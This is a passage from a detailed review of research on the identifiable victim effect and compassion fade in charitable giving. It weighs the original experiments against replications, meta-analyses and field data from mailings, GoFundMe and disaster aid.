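Donations to Rokia fell from $2.83 to $1.36, while donations in response to the statistics rose by only 9 cents. The lesson made people more consistent but lowered the average gift across both letters from $2.00 to $1.31. The researchers wrote that in this situation insight "seems to breed callousness", though they thought the full story was more complicated.

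Participants may also have been trying to please the experimenter. A person who reads that people give *more* to a specific victim may take this as a hint that they give too much. Study 2 was meant to rule this out. Everyone read a lesson, but half of the participants got a version saying that people react *less* strongly to statistics, which might suggest that they should give more to the millions. Donations did not differ significantly between the two versions, and the researchers concluded that the wording could not explain Study 1's results.

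That conclusion is too strong for a study with about 25 people in each group. Donations for the famine victims were 31 cents higher after the "less" version, and a study this small could easily miss a real difference of that size. Every group in Study 2 read a lesson, so the study cannot show that teaching lowers donations. It does show low gifts to Rokia, of $1.00 and $1.37, in two more groups that had read a lesson.

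The evidence that an explicit lesson reduces giving is therefore a single comparison in Study 1 between two groups of roughly thirty people each, both of which read about Rokia. The effect also depends on Rokia's letter raising more money than the statistics when no lesson is given, because otherwise there would be no advantage for the lesson to remove.

The researchers did not think careful thought always makes people less generous. They cited an experiment by Skitka and others in which people judged whether patients with AIDS deserved subsidized drugs. When a second task distracted them, both liberals and conservatives gave less help to patients they blamed for their illness. Liberals who could think without distraction overcame this harsh first reaction and helped these patients as much as the others.

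### Adding statistics, or arithmetic

Study 3 had no lesson. One group read about Rokia, one read the statistics, and one read both but could still give only to Rokia. The extra information about the crisis did not increase giving. The group that read both gave an average of $1.43, which is 40% less than people gave after reading about Rokia alone and not significantly more than they gave after reading the statistics alone.

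The researchers suggest that the statistics reminded people of all the children their gift would not reach. They also accept the simpler explanation that $5 seems trivial beside several national emergencies. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two. It also did not test joint evaluation in the strict sense, because nobody compared two appeals or chose where to send the money.

To avoid the drop-in-the-bucket problem, Study 4 kept the same letters but changed the task people did beforehand. Some answered questions such as how far an object moving at five feet per minute travels in 360 seconds, while others wrote down the feeling that a word such as "baby" gave them. People gave Rokia $2.34 after the feeling task and $1.19 after the arithmetic. Donations for the famine victims hardly differed, at $1.45 after the feeling task and $1.54 after the arithmetic.

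The paper concludes that calculation weakens the appeal of an identified victim. But Study 4 had no group that read the letter without doing an exercise first, so its results could also mean that thinking about babies made people more generous to a little girl. Donations to Rokia in the untreated groups of Studies 1 and 3 ($2.83 and $2.38) favour the paper's conclusion, because they are close to the feeling group's $2.34 and far from the arithmetic group's $1.19. The comparison is rough, however, because the studies tested different people on different occasions and Study 4 had only about forty people in each group.

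Across all four studies, average donations for the famine victims stayed between $1.12 and $1.54 whatever people had read or done first, while those to Rokia ranged from $1.00 to $2.83. If the results are reliable, her advantage disappears easily, and a charity that prints a few sobering facts beside the photograph may lose it.

### The replication

The effect has remained popular with researchers and fundraisers. Small, by then a professor of marketing at Yale, told the social research podcast Social Science Bites (2023) that presenting an identifiable person in need tends to bring in more donations than citing a statistic about tens of thousands of people who suffer in the same way.

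In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reported a preregistered replication of *Sympathy and callousness* (2007) that found no identifiable-victim effect. The partial eta squared was 0.000 (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.003), compared with 0.06 in the original Study 1.

An eta squared of 0.06 corresponds to a d of about 0.5, and 0.003 to a d of about 0.11. If donations varied as much as in the 2007 study, where the standard deviation was around $2, the largest difference compatible with the replication is a little over 20 cents. In the 2007 study, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found a difference of $1.66 among people who read no lesson.

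The main objection to the replication is that its donations were hypothetical. In the 2007 study, people received five one-dollar bills and could donate them in a sealed envelope, losing whatever they gave. Hypothetical donations could hide an effect in two ways. People may name generous sums for every cause, leaving little room for donations to be higher with one letter than another. They may also feel less when nothing is at stake. Small and Loewenstein made this second point in 2003, when their 42 students reported no extra sympathy for the family that Habitat had chosen. They called the result unsurprising because people are less emotionally engaged when they consider a charity hypothetically.

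The objection that hypothetical donations cannot reveal the effect is reasonable, and only a large study with real money could settle it. But anyone who relies on it must also discard much of the evidence for the effect and accept a narrower claim than the usual one, because psychologists have long counted hypothetical donations as evidence. The other famous experiment on the subject, which Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov published in 2005, asked people what they would be willing to contribute to the treatment of sick children.

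That experiment also failed to replicate. It varied both identification and the number of children, but it included a direct comparison between one child with a name, age and picture and one child without them. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, an entry in an online index of replications, quotes the 2024 attempt by Majumder and others, who found no difference in what people would contribute to the two. Both versions describe one sick child, so the objection that Rokia's letter and the famine statistics differ in too many ways does not apply to this result. FORRT lists no replication of Maier and colleagues' own study, but it cautions that a missing entry means only that nobody has indexed one.

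### Pooling the experiments

One failed replication can be a fluke, so it helps to look at the average over many studies. *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), a meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley, combined 41 effects from 22 experiments. The average correlation between identification and helping was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.05. That is a d of about 0.1, compared with nearly 0.9 in the untaught groups of Study 1.

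Lee and Feeley found the effect reliable mainly when the appeal was about a single victim and had features such as a photographed child, poverty, a victim with little responsibility for their own situation, or a request for money. These conditions might explain why studies disagree, but such patterns are easy to find after the fact. Experiments that photograph a poor child also tend to share other features, and with 41 effects there are few in each category. Rokia's letter meets every condition on the list, so the 2007 experiment should be one of the easiest to replicate, but Maier and colleagues found no effect when they repeated it.

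A more serious problem is publication bias, which arises when journals publish significant results and researchers leave the others unpublished. The average published effect is then too high. Maier and colleagues reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data with a method that fits many statistical models and averages them, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. The models differ in whether they assume a real effect and whether they allow for publication bias.

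There was moderate evidence of publication bias, and correcting for it reduced the average correlation from 0.05 to 0.002, with an interval from 0 to 0.004. In the 2007 experiments, a correlation of 0.002 would mean a difference in donations of less than one cent. The Bayes factor was 14.93 in favour of no effect, so the data were about fifteen times as likely under the models without an effect as under those with one. Someone who started out thinking an effect and no effect equally likely should now be about 94% confident that there is no effect.

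The three largest studies in the collection all had correlations close to zero, and the one with 12,802 participants had a correlation of 0.004.

Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the reanalysis's method, robust Bayesian meta-analysis, shrinks real effects too much. The method's prior assumptions about effect sizes pull the estimate towards zero, and mixing in models whose effect is exactly zero pulls it further. If so, an estimate near zero does not by itself show that the true average is near zero. The Bayes factor is a separate result, but it also depends on prior assumptions. It compares an effect of zero with a range of possible effects, and if most of that range consists of larger effects, it can favour zero even when there is a real but very small effect.

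We therefore cannot determine from the pooled evidence or the replication whether the average effect is zero or very small. Lee and Feeley's correlation of 0.05 corresponds to an eta squared of 0.0025, which is just inside Maier and colleagues' interval. The replication is inconsistent with the large effect reported in 2007 but consistent with this small one.

The original results are still hard to explain if the true effect was that small. With a d of 0.1, two studies the size of Studies 1 and 3 would both show a significant advantage for Rokia less than once in a hundred attempts. Perhaps people on that campus, who had real money to give, responded much more strongly to her than people making online or hypothetical donations do. Or the published studies may be a lucky selection from a larger number of attempts. The evidence of publication bias makes the second explanation more likely, but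 it applies to the literature as a whole and does not show what happened in Pennsylvania.

### Narrower versions of the claim

Identifying a victim may affect people's feelings more reliably than their donations. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports experiments that compared an appeal without a picture to one with a picture of a child, sometimes with a description as well. The pictures and descriptions did not raise the amount people were willing to donate in any of three experiments, but they did produce stronger feelings in the two studies that measured emotion with this material.

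Another experiment adapted material that had previously produced the identifiable-victim effect. Some participants read about a hospital's work, and others read a personal letter from the parents of a child with cancer. The letter upset people more, but those who read it were willing to donate less than those who read about the hospital.

Other researchers argue that identification matters only for some donors or some victims. Kogut, Ritov and colleagues (2018), in *How far is the suffering?*, proposed that identifying a victim makes up for psychological distance, meaning how remote the victim seems. A week after the August 2016 earthquake in central Italy, they asked 135 current and former students of the University of Padua whether they would donate. Some read about Giovanni, a young man who had lost his home, and others about many young people in the same position. About 60% were willing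 to help Giovanni and 49% the unnamed group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). Among those who read about the group, people who felt far from the disaster were less willing to give, whereas among those who read about Giovanni, how far they felt made no difference.

The number of kilometres between the students and the earthquake had no effect, which raises the possibility that some students said they felt far away because they did not want to help. Kogut and colleagues therefore assigned the distance themselves in a second study, asking 215 Israeli students to imagine that a sick child lived in their neighbourhood, their town or their country. The students offered about 20% more when the child had a name and a picture, again just short of significance (p = 0.064). Greater distance reduced offers to the unnamed child but not to the named one. A third study used actual donations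 and identified a sick student only by initials. The researchers report that the three studies together support the same pattern.

Mood may matter as well. Sabato and Kogut (2021) found in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad* that participants put in a bad mood gave more to identified people than to unidentified ones, while participants in a good mood showed no such preference. *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no advantage for appeals about one victim over appeals about many, and suggests that differences in analytical thinking could also explain some of the conflicting results.

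These conditional claims are plausible, and an effect that is real in some circumstances could disappear in an average over all of them, but they are harder to establish than the original claim. To show that identification works only at a distance or only in a bad mood, researchers have to show that its effect differs between conditions, which usually takes far more participants than detecting the effect itself. The two distance experiments described above had 135 and 215 participants, fewer than would be needed to detect even the simple effect at the size Lee and Feeley estimated. Until large preregistered studies confirm these claims, they are better treated as hypotheses than as explanations of why the main effect failed to appear.

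Small and Loewenstein started with the narrowest version of the claim, that people give more once the recipient has been chosen. Neither of the 2024 replications contradicts this, because neither varied whether the recipient had already been chosen. One compared Rokia with famine statistics, and the other compared sick children with and without a name and picture. The positive evidence is still thin. One experiment assigned people by session, and another had a result right at the threshold of significance. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the housing study, researchers would need about 230 people for each letter, twice as many as Small and Loewenstein had.

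## Experiments that vary the number of victims

The letter about Rokia differed from the famine statistics in both the number of victims and whether they were identified, and either difference could explain the larger gifts to her. Experimenters can separate the two by varying them independently. Some people read about one named child, some about several named children, and others about one or several unnamed children.

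### One sick child or eight

Kogut and Ritov ran the best-known experiment of this kind at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. They told each of 247 students about either one child or eight children whose lives were in danger. A new drug could cure them, but only if the public soon raised 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000). The sum was the same for one child as for eight, and raising only part of it would save nobody. The students then said how much they would give, but did not have to pay.

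Some students learned nothing else about the children. Others learned their ages, their ages and first names, or their ages and first names along with a picture. Each single child's picture came from a group portrait of all eight, so students shown one child and students shown the group were considering the same set of children. The table gives the average gift in shekels.

| What students learned | One child | Eight children |
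|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and picture | 84 | 43 |

Gifts to the group of eight stayed between 43 and 47 shekels regardless of what the students knew about the children, while gifts to the single child ranged from 26 to 84. A single pictured child received nearly twice as much as eight pictured children. Without any identifying details, one child and eight received about the same.

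Averaged over all versions, the number of children had no significant effect, which Kogut and Ritov called quantity neglect. This is scope insensitivity in a case where the number should clearly matter, since the total cost was the same for one child as for eight.

The averages are imprecise because each comes from only about 31 students and gifts varied widely. The standard deviation was 77 shekels for the child with a picture and 123 for the child with only a name and age. Only the version with a picture differed significantly from the version with no details. The evidence that identification matters more for one child than for eight was modest (p = 0.04).

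In a second study with 112 students, Kogut and Ritov used only two versions of the appeal, one with no details and one with all of them. Identification again raised gifts for the single child but not for the group, with stronger statistical evidence than in the first study (p = 0.009, partial eta squared 0.062). Students reported the most distress over the identified single child. A third study found the same pattern of giving with real money.

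Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, report another experiment with real money. After earning 20 shekels for a different task, 153 students could put any amount in a sealed envelope for children with cancer. Students gave an average of 10.7 shekels when they read about a single identified child and 5.0 when they read about an identified group, a large difference (d of about 0.9). More than 90% of those who read about the single identified child gave something.

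The researchers expected identification to make no difference to gifts for the group, but the identified group received significantly less than the unidentified one. Part of the gap between gifts to one child and gifts to eight therefore came from unusually low giving to the eight, which extra sympathy for a single child can't explain.

Kogut and Ritov also considered a more practical reason for favouring one child. A single family could hardly raise 1.5 million shekels, but eight families might each raise an eighth of it, so the single child may have seemed to need the public's help more. They tested this possibility in two follow-up studies and still attributed the gap to stronger feelings about a single identified victim.

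### The same design with 1,835 people

Majumder and others repeated the second study, which had 112 students, with 2,003 Americans recruited online in 2019. They kept 1,835 after applying exclusion rules they had fixed in advance. The drug now cost $500,000, and participants imagined they had just earned $5 and could donate any whole number of dollars. The researchers used the four original versions and added four that described the named children as either American or Russian.

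Identification did not matter more for one child than for eight. Across all eight versions, the partial eta squared for this interaction was 0.001, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.003, compared with 0.062 in the original study. Majumder and others also found no interaction when they looked only at the four original versions, where neither the number of children nor identification had an effect of its own. Ratings of distress and sympathy showed the same pattern. Participants did offer less to Russian children than to American ones (d = 0.24).

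The $5 limit may have hidden some differences. The average gift was about $3 in every version, and about 36% of those who read about identified American children offered the full $5. In the original study, students could offer any amount.

But the limit probably does not explain the whole result. The researchers still detected the lower gifts to Russian children, and the limit could not have affected the distress ratings, which used a separate seven-point scale. A more serious difference is that the researchers slightly distorted the children's pictures to make them harder to recognize. In the 2005 experiment with four levels of identification, only the picture made a significant difference, so the distortion might have weakened the effect. The participants were also American adults instead of Israeli students. These differences are reasons to be cautious, but an effect that depends on such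 details would be of little use to a charity.

Like the second study, the replication used hypothetical gifts. It is therefore direct evidence against that study's finding, and less direct evidence against the findings of the experiments in which Kogut and Ritov's students gave real money.

Majumder and others found no special preference for a single identified child, but they point out that this does not show that people respond sensibly to numbers, since participants gave no more to save eight children than to save one. The $5 limit ruled out a strictly proportional response, but most people who gave less than $5 to one child could have given at least a dollar more for eight, and on average people didn't.

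### From one child to two

A comparison of one child with eight can't show where giving starts to fall. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) proposed that the fall may start with the second child. They gave one group of Swedish students the letter about Rokia, gave a second group a similar letter they had written about a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, and told a third group that their gift would go to both children. Later studies also included groups of eight children. The table shows the average gift in Swedish crowns. The maximum possible gift was 70 crowns in the first three studies.

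| Study | Gifts | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (208 people) | Hypothetical | 37.7 | 26.3 | |
| 1b (168 people) | Real | 24.5 | 21.5 | |
| 2 (107 people) | Real | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| 3 (131 people), unrelated children | Hypothetical | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| 3, children described as a family | Hypothetical | | 32.9 | 32.1 |

Gifts were smaller for a group of unrelated children than for one child in every study that compared them, which is evidence of compassion fade and not just of insensitivity. But the drop from one child to two was much smaller when students gave real money (12% and 6%) than when the gifts were hypothetical (30% and 19%).

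The evidence that giving falls when a second child is added is also weaker than the article suggests. Västfjäll and colleagues report the difference in Study 1b as significant at the 5% level, but their result (t = 1.67) is significant at that level only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.10. The result in Study 1a is statistically much stronger, but the donations were hypothetical.

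In Study 2, every student saw appeals for one, two and eight children, in separate blocks of eight appeals. The students knew that the researchers would pick one of their decisions at random and carry it out. This design makes the comparison more precise because it compares each student's gifts to eight children with the same student's gifts to one. The downward trend was clear (p < 0.001), but the average gift fell by only 14% from one child to eight. A charity might notice a drop of that size, if the effect is real.

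Study 3 suggests that the drop depends on how people see the group. When the children appeared in a single photograph as members of one family, students offered about as much for eight as others did for one. Västfjäll and colleagues conclude that people respond to a family as one unit, much as they respond to one person. The 131 students were split among five versions, so each average comes from only about 26 people, and the difference between two unrelated children and a family of two was again significant only in a one-sided test. Students who saw the family of eight also rated its need higher than others rated the need of eight unrelated children. Some may have thought that one household with eight hungry children was in more trouble.

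In a fourth study, 559 students in Oregon chose between two plans for responding to the derailment of a train carrying poisonous chemicals. Under the safer plan, either 40 or 60 people would die, with equal probability. Under the riskier plan, either 150 people or none would die, and about half the students chose it. In other versions, the riskier plan's better outcome was the death of one, two or three named engineers instead of no deaths. Support for that plan fell to 34% with one engineer and 33% with two, then rose to 40% with three, though the rise from two to three was not significant.

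Västfjäll and colleagues interpret the first drop as reluctance to let an identified person die. But adding an engineer also removed the possibility that nobody would die, which many students had said attracted them to the riskier plan. One unnamed engineer might have had the same effect, but no version tested that.

People also gave less to a conservation appeal when it showed more animals. In an experiment reported in *The effects of embodying wildlife in virtual reality on conservation behaviors*, people watched a virtual reality message about either one sea turtle or seven. Those who saw one donated $2.90 on average, and those who saw seven donated $1.86. The experiment had only 60 participants, and the p-value (0.03) was not far below the threshold for significance.

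### Larger studies without a fall

Other researchers have looked for a fall in giving as the number of victims rises and not found one. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) began with conflicting results from earlier research. Appeals about one victim usually worked better in experiments on donations, but appeals about many often worked better in experiments on public policy. In one policy experiment, people who read about many polar bears supported climate policies more than people who read about a single bear, although the two groups did not differ in what they would do themselves.

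The conflict might have arisen because the two kinds of research measured different outcomes. To test this, Hart and colleagues asked the same participants about donations, feelings, volunteering and policy. In their first study, 924 Americans entered a draw for $50 and said how much of the prize they would give to a charity for single mothers in poverty. The appeal described one mother, five named mothers, millions of mothers, or one mother together with the millions. The number of mothers did not significantly affect donations or any other outcome, so the type of outcome did not explain the conflict. Adding the millions to one mother's story did not reduce donations, whereas adding the famine statistics to Rokia's letter had reduced them.

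In their second study, Hart and colleagues corrected several faults in the comparison between Rokia and the famine statistics. They gave 1,085 Americans the same story, except that half the versions replaced "Rokia" with girls across Kenya. They varied the picture separately, so that either story could appear with a child's photograph, a map or no picture. Average donations for one girl and for many were almost identical (p = 0.96), and the picture made no difference.

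Hart and colleagues calculated that each study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11, about twice the average correlation of 0.05 that Lee and Feeley found for identification. The studies could therefore have missed a very small effect, but they had a good chance of finding one large enough to matter to a fundraiser.

*Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022) describes a similar result with 1,177 Americans. They saw the names, ages and pictures of either one child or eight children from Darfur and then imagined having $25 in their wallet. People felt more compassion for the eight, but the amounts they offered did not differ significantly (p = 0.07). The experiment repeated a 2011 test of whether people suppress their feelings to avoid the cost of helping, with about ten times as many participants. The 2022 article notes that published comparisons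 of one victim with many have found moderate decreases, no difference or small increases.

Sample size explains much of this disagreement. In the experiments described above, people gave less to larger groups only in samples of fewer than 250 participants. None of the four experiments with more than 900 participants showed a significant decrease, nor did the preregistered analysis of the largest. We would expect this pattern if the true effect were close to zero and small studies with striking results were more likely to be published.

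Several of the small experiments also used real money, whereas the large ones asked what people would give from imaginary earnings or from a prize they might win. People may give less to a group when they have cash in hand. But Västfjäll and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since their drops in giving were smaller with real gifts than with hypothetical ones.

### What the pooled evidence adds

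In *Helping one or helping many?*, Butts and colleagues pooled 41 studies with 95 independent samples and 13,259 people. Larger groups of victims received less help on average, whether researchers measured intentions or behavior. People also expected to feel less good about helping larger groups and thought their help would achieve less, but group size had no significant effect on empathic concern.

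This average supports compassion fade more strongly than any single small experiment, and it covers actual behaviour as well as intentions. But pooling small studies does not remove publication bias. The samples average about 140 people, or 70 in each of two equal groups, and at that size a difference is significant only if d reaches about 0.33. If significant results are more likely to be published, the average could show a fall even if people typically gave the same to one victim as to many. The reanalysis of Lee and Feeley's data found publication bias in the related research on identified victims.

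Cultural differences may also help explain why results vary among the pooled studies and between countries. Kogut, Slovic and Vastfjall (2015), in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, found the singularity effect among western Israelis but not among Bedouin participants, whose culture places more weight on the group. In a second study, people with more collectivist values were more likely to contribute to a group. However, if the effect is typical of individualist cultures, the large American samples should have shown it, and they did not.

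We can be more confident that giving fails to rise as the number of victims grows than that it falls. The failure to rise appears in small and large studies, with real and hypothetical money, and even in experiments designed to challenge the singularity effect. The evidence that giving falls is less consistent, and the size of any fall is uncertain.

### Choosing between one child and eight

Each student saw only one appeal, so those who gave more to save one child did not know that others were giving less to save eight for the same total sum. In a second experiment, Kogut and Ritov tested whether the preference for the single child would hold when people compared the two appeals directly. Participants who had to choose between contributing to the single child and to the group favoured the group.

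A direct choice makes the numbers easier to judge, and it also makes people look for a reason they can defend, such as saving seven more children. Kogut and Ritov cite a similar reversal from earlier work. People offered more to save dolphins than to prevent skin cancer in farm workers when they considered each problem alone, but favoured the farm workers when they considered both together.

Meier (2023) notes in *Compassion for all* that recent studies have also reversed compassion fade by showing the same people appeals for groups of different sizes. But the students in Västfjäll and colleagues' second study saw appeals for one, two and eight children and still gave slightly less to the larger groups. Unlike Kogut and Ritov's participants, they never had to choose between one child and a group, and they saw the different group sizes in separate blocks.

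People choosing directly between two projects can also favor the one that helps fewer people when another feature seems more important. Erlandsson found that, when participants could see both numbers, more chose to support a project for four children than one for six adults. They may have had good reason to put children first, since a child who survives usually has more years to live.

Even when people choose to help the group instead of the individual, their choice shows only which they prefer, not by how much. Someone who gives 10 shekels to save eight children instead of one might have given the same amount to save two or eighty. To find out whether concern grows in proportion to the number of victims, researchers have to vary that number and measure how much the gift changes.

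More careful thought doesn't reliably increase help for groups either. In another experiment, some participants had to think hard before donating, and others considered how much each feature of the decision should matter. Both exercises removed the single victim's advantage by lowering gifts to that victim, while gifts to the group stayed the same. The lesson on the identifiable-victim effect had similarly lowered donations to Rokia.

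### Asking about one person first

*Unit Asking*, a 2013 article by Hsee, Zhang and others, proposed that fundraisers ask donors what they would hypothetically give to help one member of a group before asking what they will give to the whole group. This lets fundraisers ask about both one child and twenty, even though they usually can't offer donors a choice between the two. A person who has just said they would give $10 for one pupil may feel that $10 for twenty pupils is too little. The technique adds almost nothing to the cost of an appeal, and Hsee and others found that it raised donations in both real and hypothetical campaigns.

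In an imaginary appeal, a kindergarten principal wanted to buy Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. People who considered only one child offered about $15, and people who considered only the whole group offered about $18. The average gift for 20 children was about a fifth larger than for one, and the difference was not statistically significant. People who first named a sum for one child offered much more for the group than those who did not (d = 0.88).

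Simmons (2013), in *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations*, repeated the unit-asking experiment twice. He first used his own version of the materials with about 100 people in each condition, then the original materials with about 150. Unit asking raised gifts both times (d = 0.24, p = 0.09, then d = 0.48, p < 0.001), though by less than in the original experiment.

Simmons also found that people who saw only one version offered more for twenty children than for one, and the difference was significant even with the original materials. So people in separate evaluation do not always give the same amount regardless of the number of victims. This also complicates the case for unit asking, because someone who names a low figure for one child may anchor on it when deciding what to give to twenty.

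A larger gift to the group doesn't show that donors are paying attention to the group's size. Suppose a woman is asked what she would give to one pupil and then to the whole class, and she offers $5 and then $15. If she would offer $15 to a class of five or a class of fifty, the first question has made her more generous without making her sensitive to scope. To tell the difference, researchers have to use unit asking with groups of different sizes.

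*Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023) reports four such studies of donation decisions, with 2,045 participants. People did not offer more when the group was larger. Asking about one person first (unit asking) produced a one-time increase in donations, regardless of group size. A longer version, which asked about more and more people until it reached the whole group, raised donations above ordinary unit asking in three of the four studies, but donations still did not increase with group size.

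A fifth study, with 537 people, replaced the donation question with the kind of willingness-to-pay question used in contingent valuation. People did respond to scope under every method of asking. This is surprising because contingent valuation produced the best-known examples of scope insensitivity. The result suggests that the kind of question matters as much as any weakness in how people handle numbers. People asked for a donation may think about what they can spare, while those asked to value a programme may think more about what it will achieve.

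Unit asking can also lower support. In one experiment, 963 Americans imagined setting policy for an aid organization and rated how much they wanted to support a project for three adults and a child with an infectious disease. Some first rated a different project, which would help only one adult, one child or three adults. They gave the main project an average rating of 67 out of 100, compared with 72 among those who rated only the main project. Rating a smaller project first also lowered support when the main project helped 20 people. Unit asking increased support only when both questions concerned the same project, so that people first considered one of its beneficiaries and then all of them.

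## Evidence from real donations and disasters

In the experiments on victims, most participants either said how much they would hypothetically give or gave from a few dollars the researchers had just handed them. Charities' records show what people do with money they earned when they could easily throw the appeal away.

### Fundraising letters to past donors

*The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving* (Lesner and Rasmussen, 2014) reports a natural field experiment, one that takes place in people's ordinary lives, using letters to 25,797 previous donors to a charity. One version of the letter focused on a single identifiable victim and another on a statistical victim. The identifiable-victim letter did not bring in significantly larger donations.

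The mailing reached about 110 times as many people as took part in Small and Loewenstein's housing study. Even if only 5,000 people had received each version, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a d of about 0.06. But a small d can be a lot of money when most people give nothing, as is usual with fundraising letters. If 5% of recipients send $50 each, the average is $2.50 per letter and the standard deviation is about $11, so a d of 0.06 is about 65 cents per letter, or a quarter of the average. Lesner and Rasmussen would almost certainly have noticed an advantage as large as that of Rokia's letter, which at least doubled gifts, but they could have missed a smaller one that would still be useful to a charity. The meta-analysis of identification includes this experiment, so the two are not independent.

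Lesner and Rasmussen also checked whether a letter reduced what people gave to other campaigns, both at the time and later. They found some evidence that it did, with no difference between the two versions of the letter. A laboratory experiment ends when the participant seals the envelope, so it can't detect this kind of loss. If a moving letter raises $1,000 in March but causes people to give $1,000 less in April, total giving has not increased.

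*The effect of effectiveness* describes another test, which the charity Freedom from Hunger ran by post. Every letter told the story of one beneficiary, and some added scientific evidence on what the charity's programme achieved. On average, the evidence changed neither the likelihood of giving nor the size of the gift, though people who had previously given large sums responded more favourably. Gifts to Rokia, by contrast, had fallen by 40% when her letter included famine statistics. Those statistics describe how many people are in need, while the charity's evidence described what a gift does for them, but the result still suggests that adding research findings to a personal story need not weaken the appeal.

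### Photographs on GoFundMe

Both mailings showed each donor one appeal. On GoFundMe, a crowdfunding website where anyone can post an appeal, visitors browse a grid of campaigns, each with a photograph, a title, a target and the amount raised so far. Meier argues that visitors are therefore in joint evaluation, comparing campaigns side by side, a setting where laboratory participants have often favoured larger groups. In March 2022 he downloaded campaigns from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. He analysed 64,024 of them, using software to count the people in each campaign's main photograph. The photographs showed an average of 2.6 people, and the campaigns raised an average of $4,390.

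Simply comparing the number of people in campaign photographs with the money raised would be misleading, because campaigns also differ in their causes. An appeal for a football team shows more people than an appeal for a sick child, and donors may care more about the child. Meier therefore controlled for GoFundMe's 18 campaign categories. He also converted each campaign's description into numbers so that he could compare campaigns with similar descriptions.

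One of Meier's methods, called double machine learning, uses a campaign's category, description and other characteristics to predict both how much money it will raise and how many people its photograph will show. Meier then checks whether campaigns that show more people than predicted also raise more money than predicted. This method can handle complicated relationships between a campaign's text and the money it raises, but it can only adjust for things that Meier recorded.

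Among campaigns with no more than twelve people in the photograph, most estimates were that each extra person went with around $25 more in donations. The results were weaker when bigger crowds were included, with no significant effect in Australia and few significant estimates in Britain. None of the 256 models in the main comparison showed a significant fall in money raised, though these were variations on the same data, not 256 separate tests. Most models that allowed the relationship to curve showed the gains shrinking as the number of people grew.

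Meier's published article reports the same kind of curve for the total raised, the number of donations and the average donation. *The Compassion Fade Effect* (Vuković, 2025) summarizes the article's figures for fundraisers. The nearly 30,000 campaigns raised about $3,500 each on average. Each additional person was associated with about 1% more donations, $25 more in total and a 50-cent increase in the average donation. Giving peaked at six people and then declined.

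These results are evidence against compassion fade, at least for up to six people, but not against scope insensitivity. At $25 for each additional person, a photograph of six people would raise $125 more than a photograph of one, which is less than 4% of what a typical campaign raised. A photograph is also a poor guide to how many people a gift will help. Meier advises someone raising money for a sick child to show the whole family, even though the gift would still pay for one child's treatment.

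The most serious remaining problem is that larger groups know more people. Many donors on GoFundMe know the person who asks them and follow a link without looking at any other campaign. A family of five has more relatives, colleagues and neighbours than one person living alone, so its campaign may raise more money even if donors ignore the photograph. To allow for people who arrive directly, Meier controlled for how often others had shared, liked or commented on a campaign. But people may share a campaign because they appear in its photograph or have just donated to it, in which case controlling for shares could distort the estimate. He repeated the analysis without these controls and found a slightly stronger effect. This makes distortion less of a concern, but neither analysis includes a measure of how many people the beneficiaries know.

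The study also has no comparison group of visitors who saw only one campaign, so it can't show that seeing several campaigns together caused people to give more to larger groups.

### Deaths and survivors

In 2000 an earthquake in Yunnan, China, killed seven people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Earthquake*, it also flattened more than 40,000 homes and left as many as 1.8 million people in need of shelter, medical care or other aid. Researchers can use disasters like this one to ask which number donors respond to, because the death toll can be so different from the number of survivors in need.

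Evangelidis and van den Bergh (2013), in *The Number of Fatalities Drives Disaster Aid*, compared private donations after natural disasters between 2000 and 2010. Disasters with more deaths were more likely to attract donations and attracted larger sums, but the number of survivors affected made no apparent difference. The Association for Psychological Science's *Disaster Relief Donations Track Number of People Killed, Not Survivors* reports their estimate of about $9,300 per death. At that rate, seven deaths would bring in about $65,000, or less than four cents for each person affected by the Yunnan earthquake.

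The number of survivors in need is not a strong reason for a single donor to give more, and the number of deaths is an even weaker one, because nobody can help the dead. A high death toll might mean that the survivors are worse off, or it might just get the disaster onto the news.

The figure of $9,300 per death is an average over disasters of very different sizes, and one enormous disaster, such as the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, can strongly influence it. We can't tell from this average whether the second thousand deaths in a disaster bring in as much as the first.

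Evangelidis and van den Bergh also ran experiments with invented disasters, so news coverage could not influence the results. Participants still allocated more money when more people had died, even if few survivors needed help. But when they directly compared an earthquake that had killed 4,500 people and affected 7,500 with one that had killed 7,500 and affected 4,500, they favoured the one with more survivors in need. They kept this focus on survivors in need when they considered a third disaster afterwards.

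The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that wording also made a difference in the experiments, which had more than 900 participants. People were more willing to give when they learned that many people were "homeless" than when they learned that many were "affected". "Affected" could describe a family without a roof or a family without electricity for an evening. Some of the insensitivity in the donation records may therefore be a reasonable response to numbers that donors couldn't interpret.

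### Competition for news time

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people. On the same day a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, and American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm. About a year earlier, on a day with less news, they had covered an Indian storm that killed 250. The United States sent relief after the earlier storm but not the later one.

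Eisensee and Strömberg's *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* tested whether this was more than a coincidence, using 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. They studied relief from the US government, which helped in about a fifth of the disasters, rather than private donations. A correlation between news and relief would prove little, since a terrible disaster attracts both. They therefore looked for events that would reduce coverage of a disaster without changing how bad it was, such as the Olympic Games or a day when the top three news stories took up an unusually large part of the evening broadcast.

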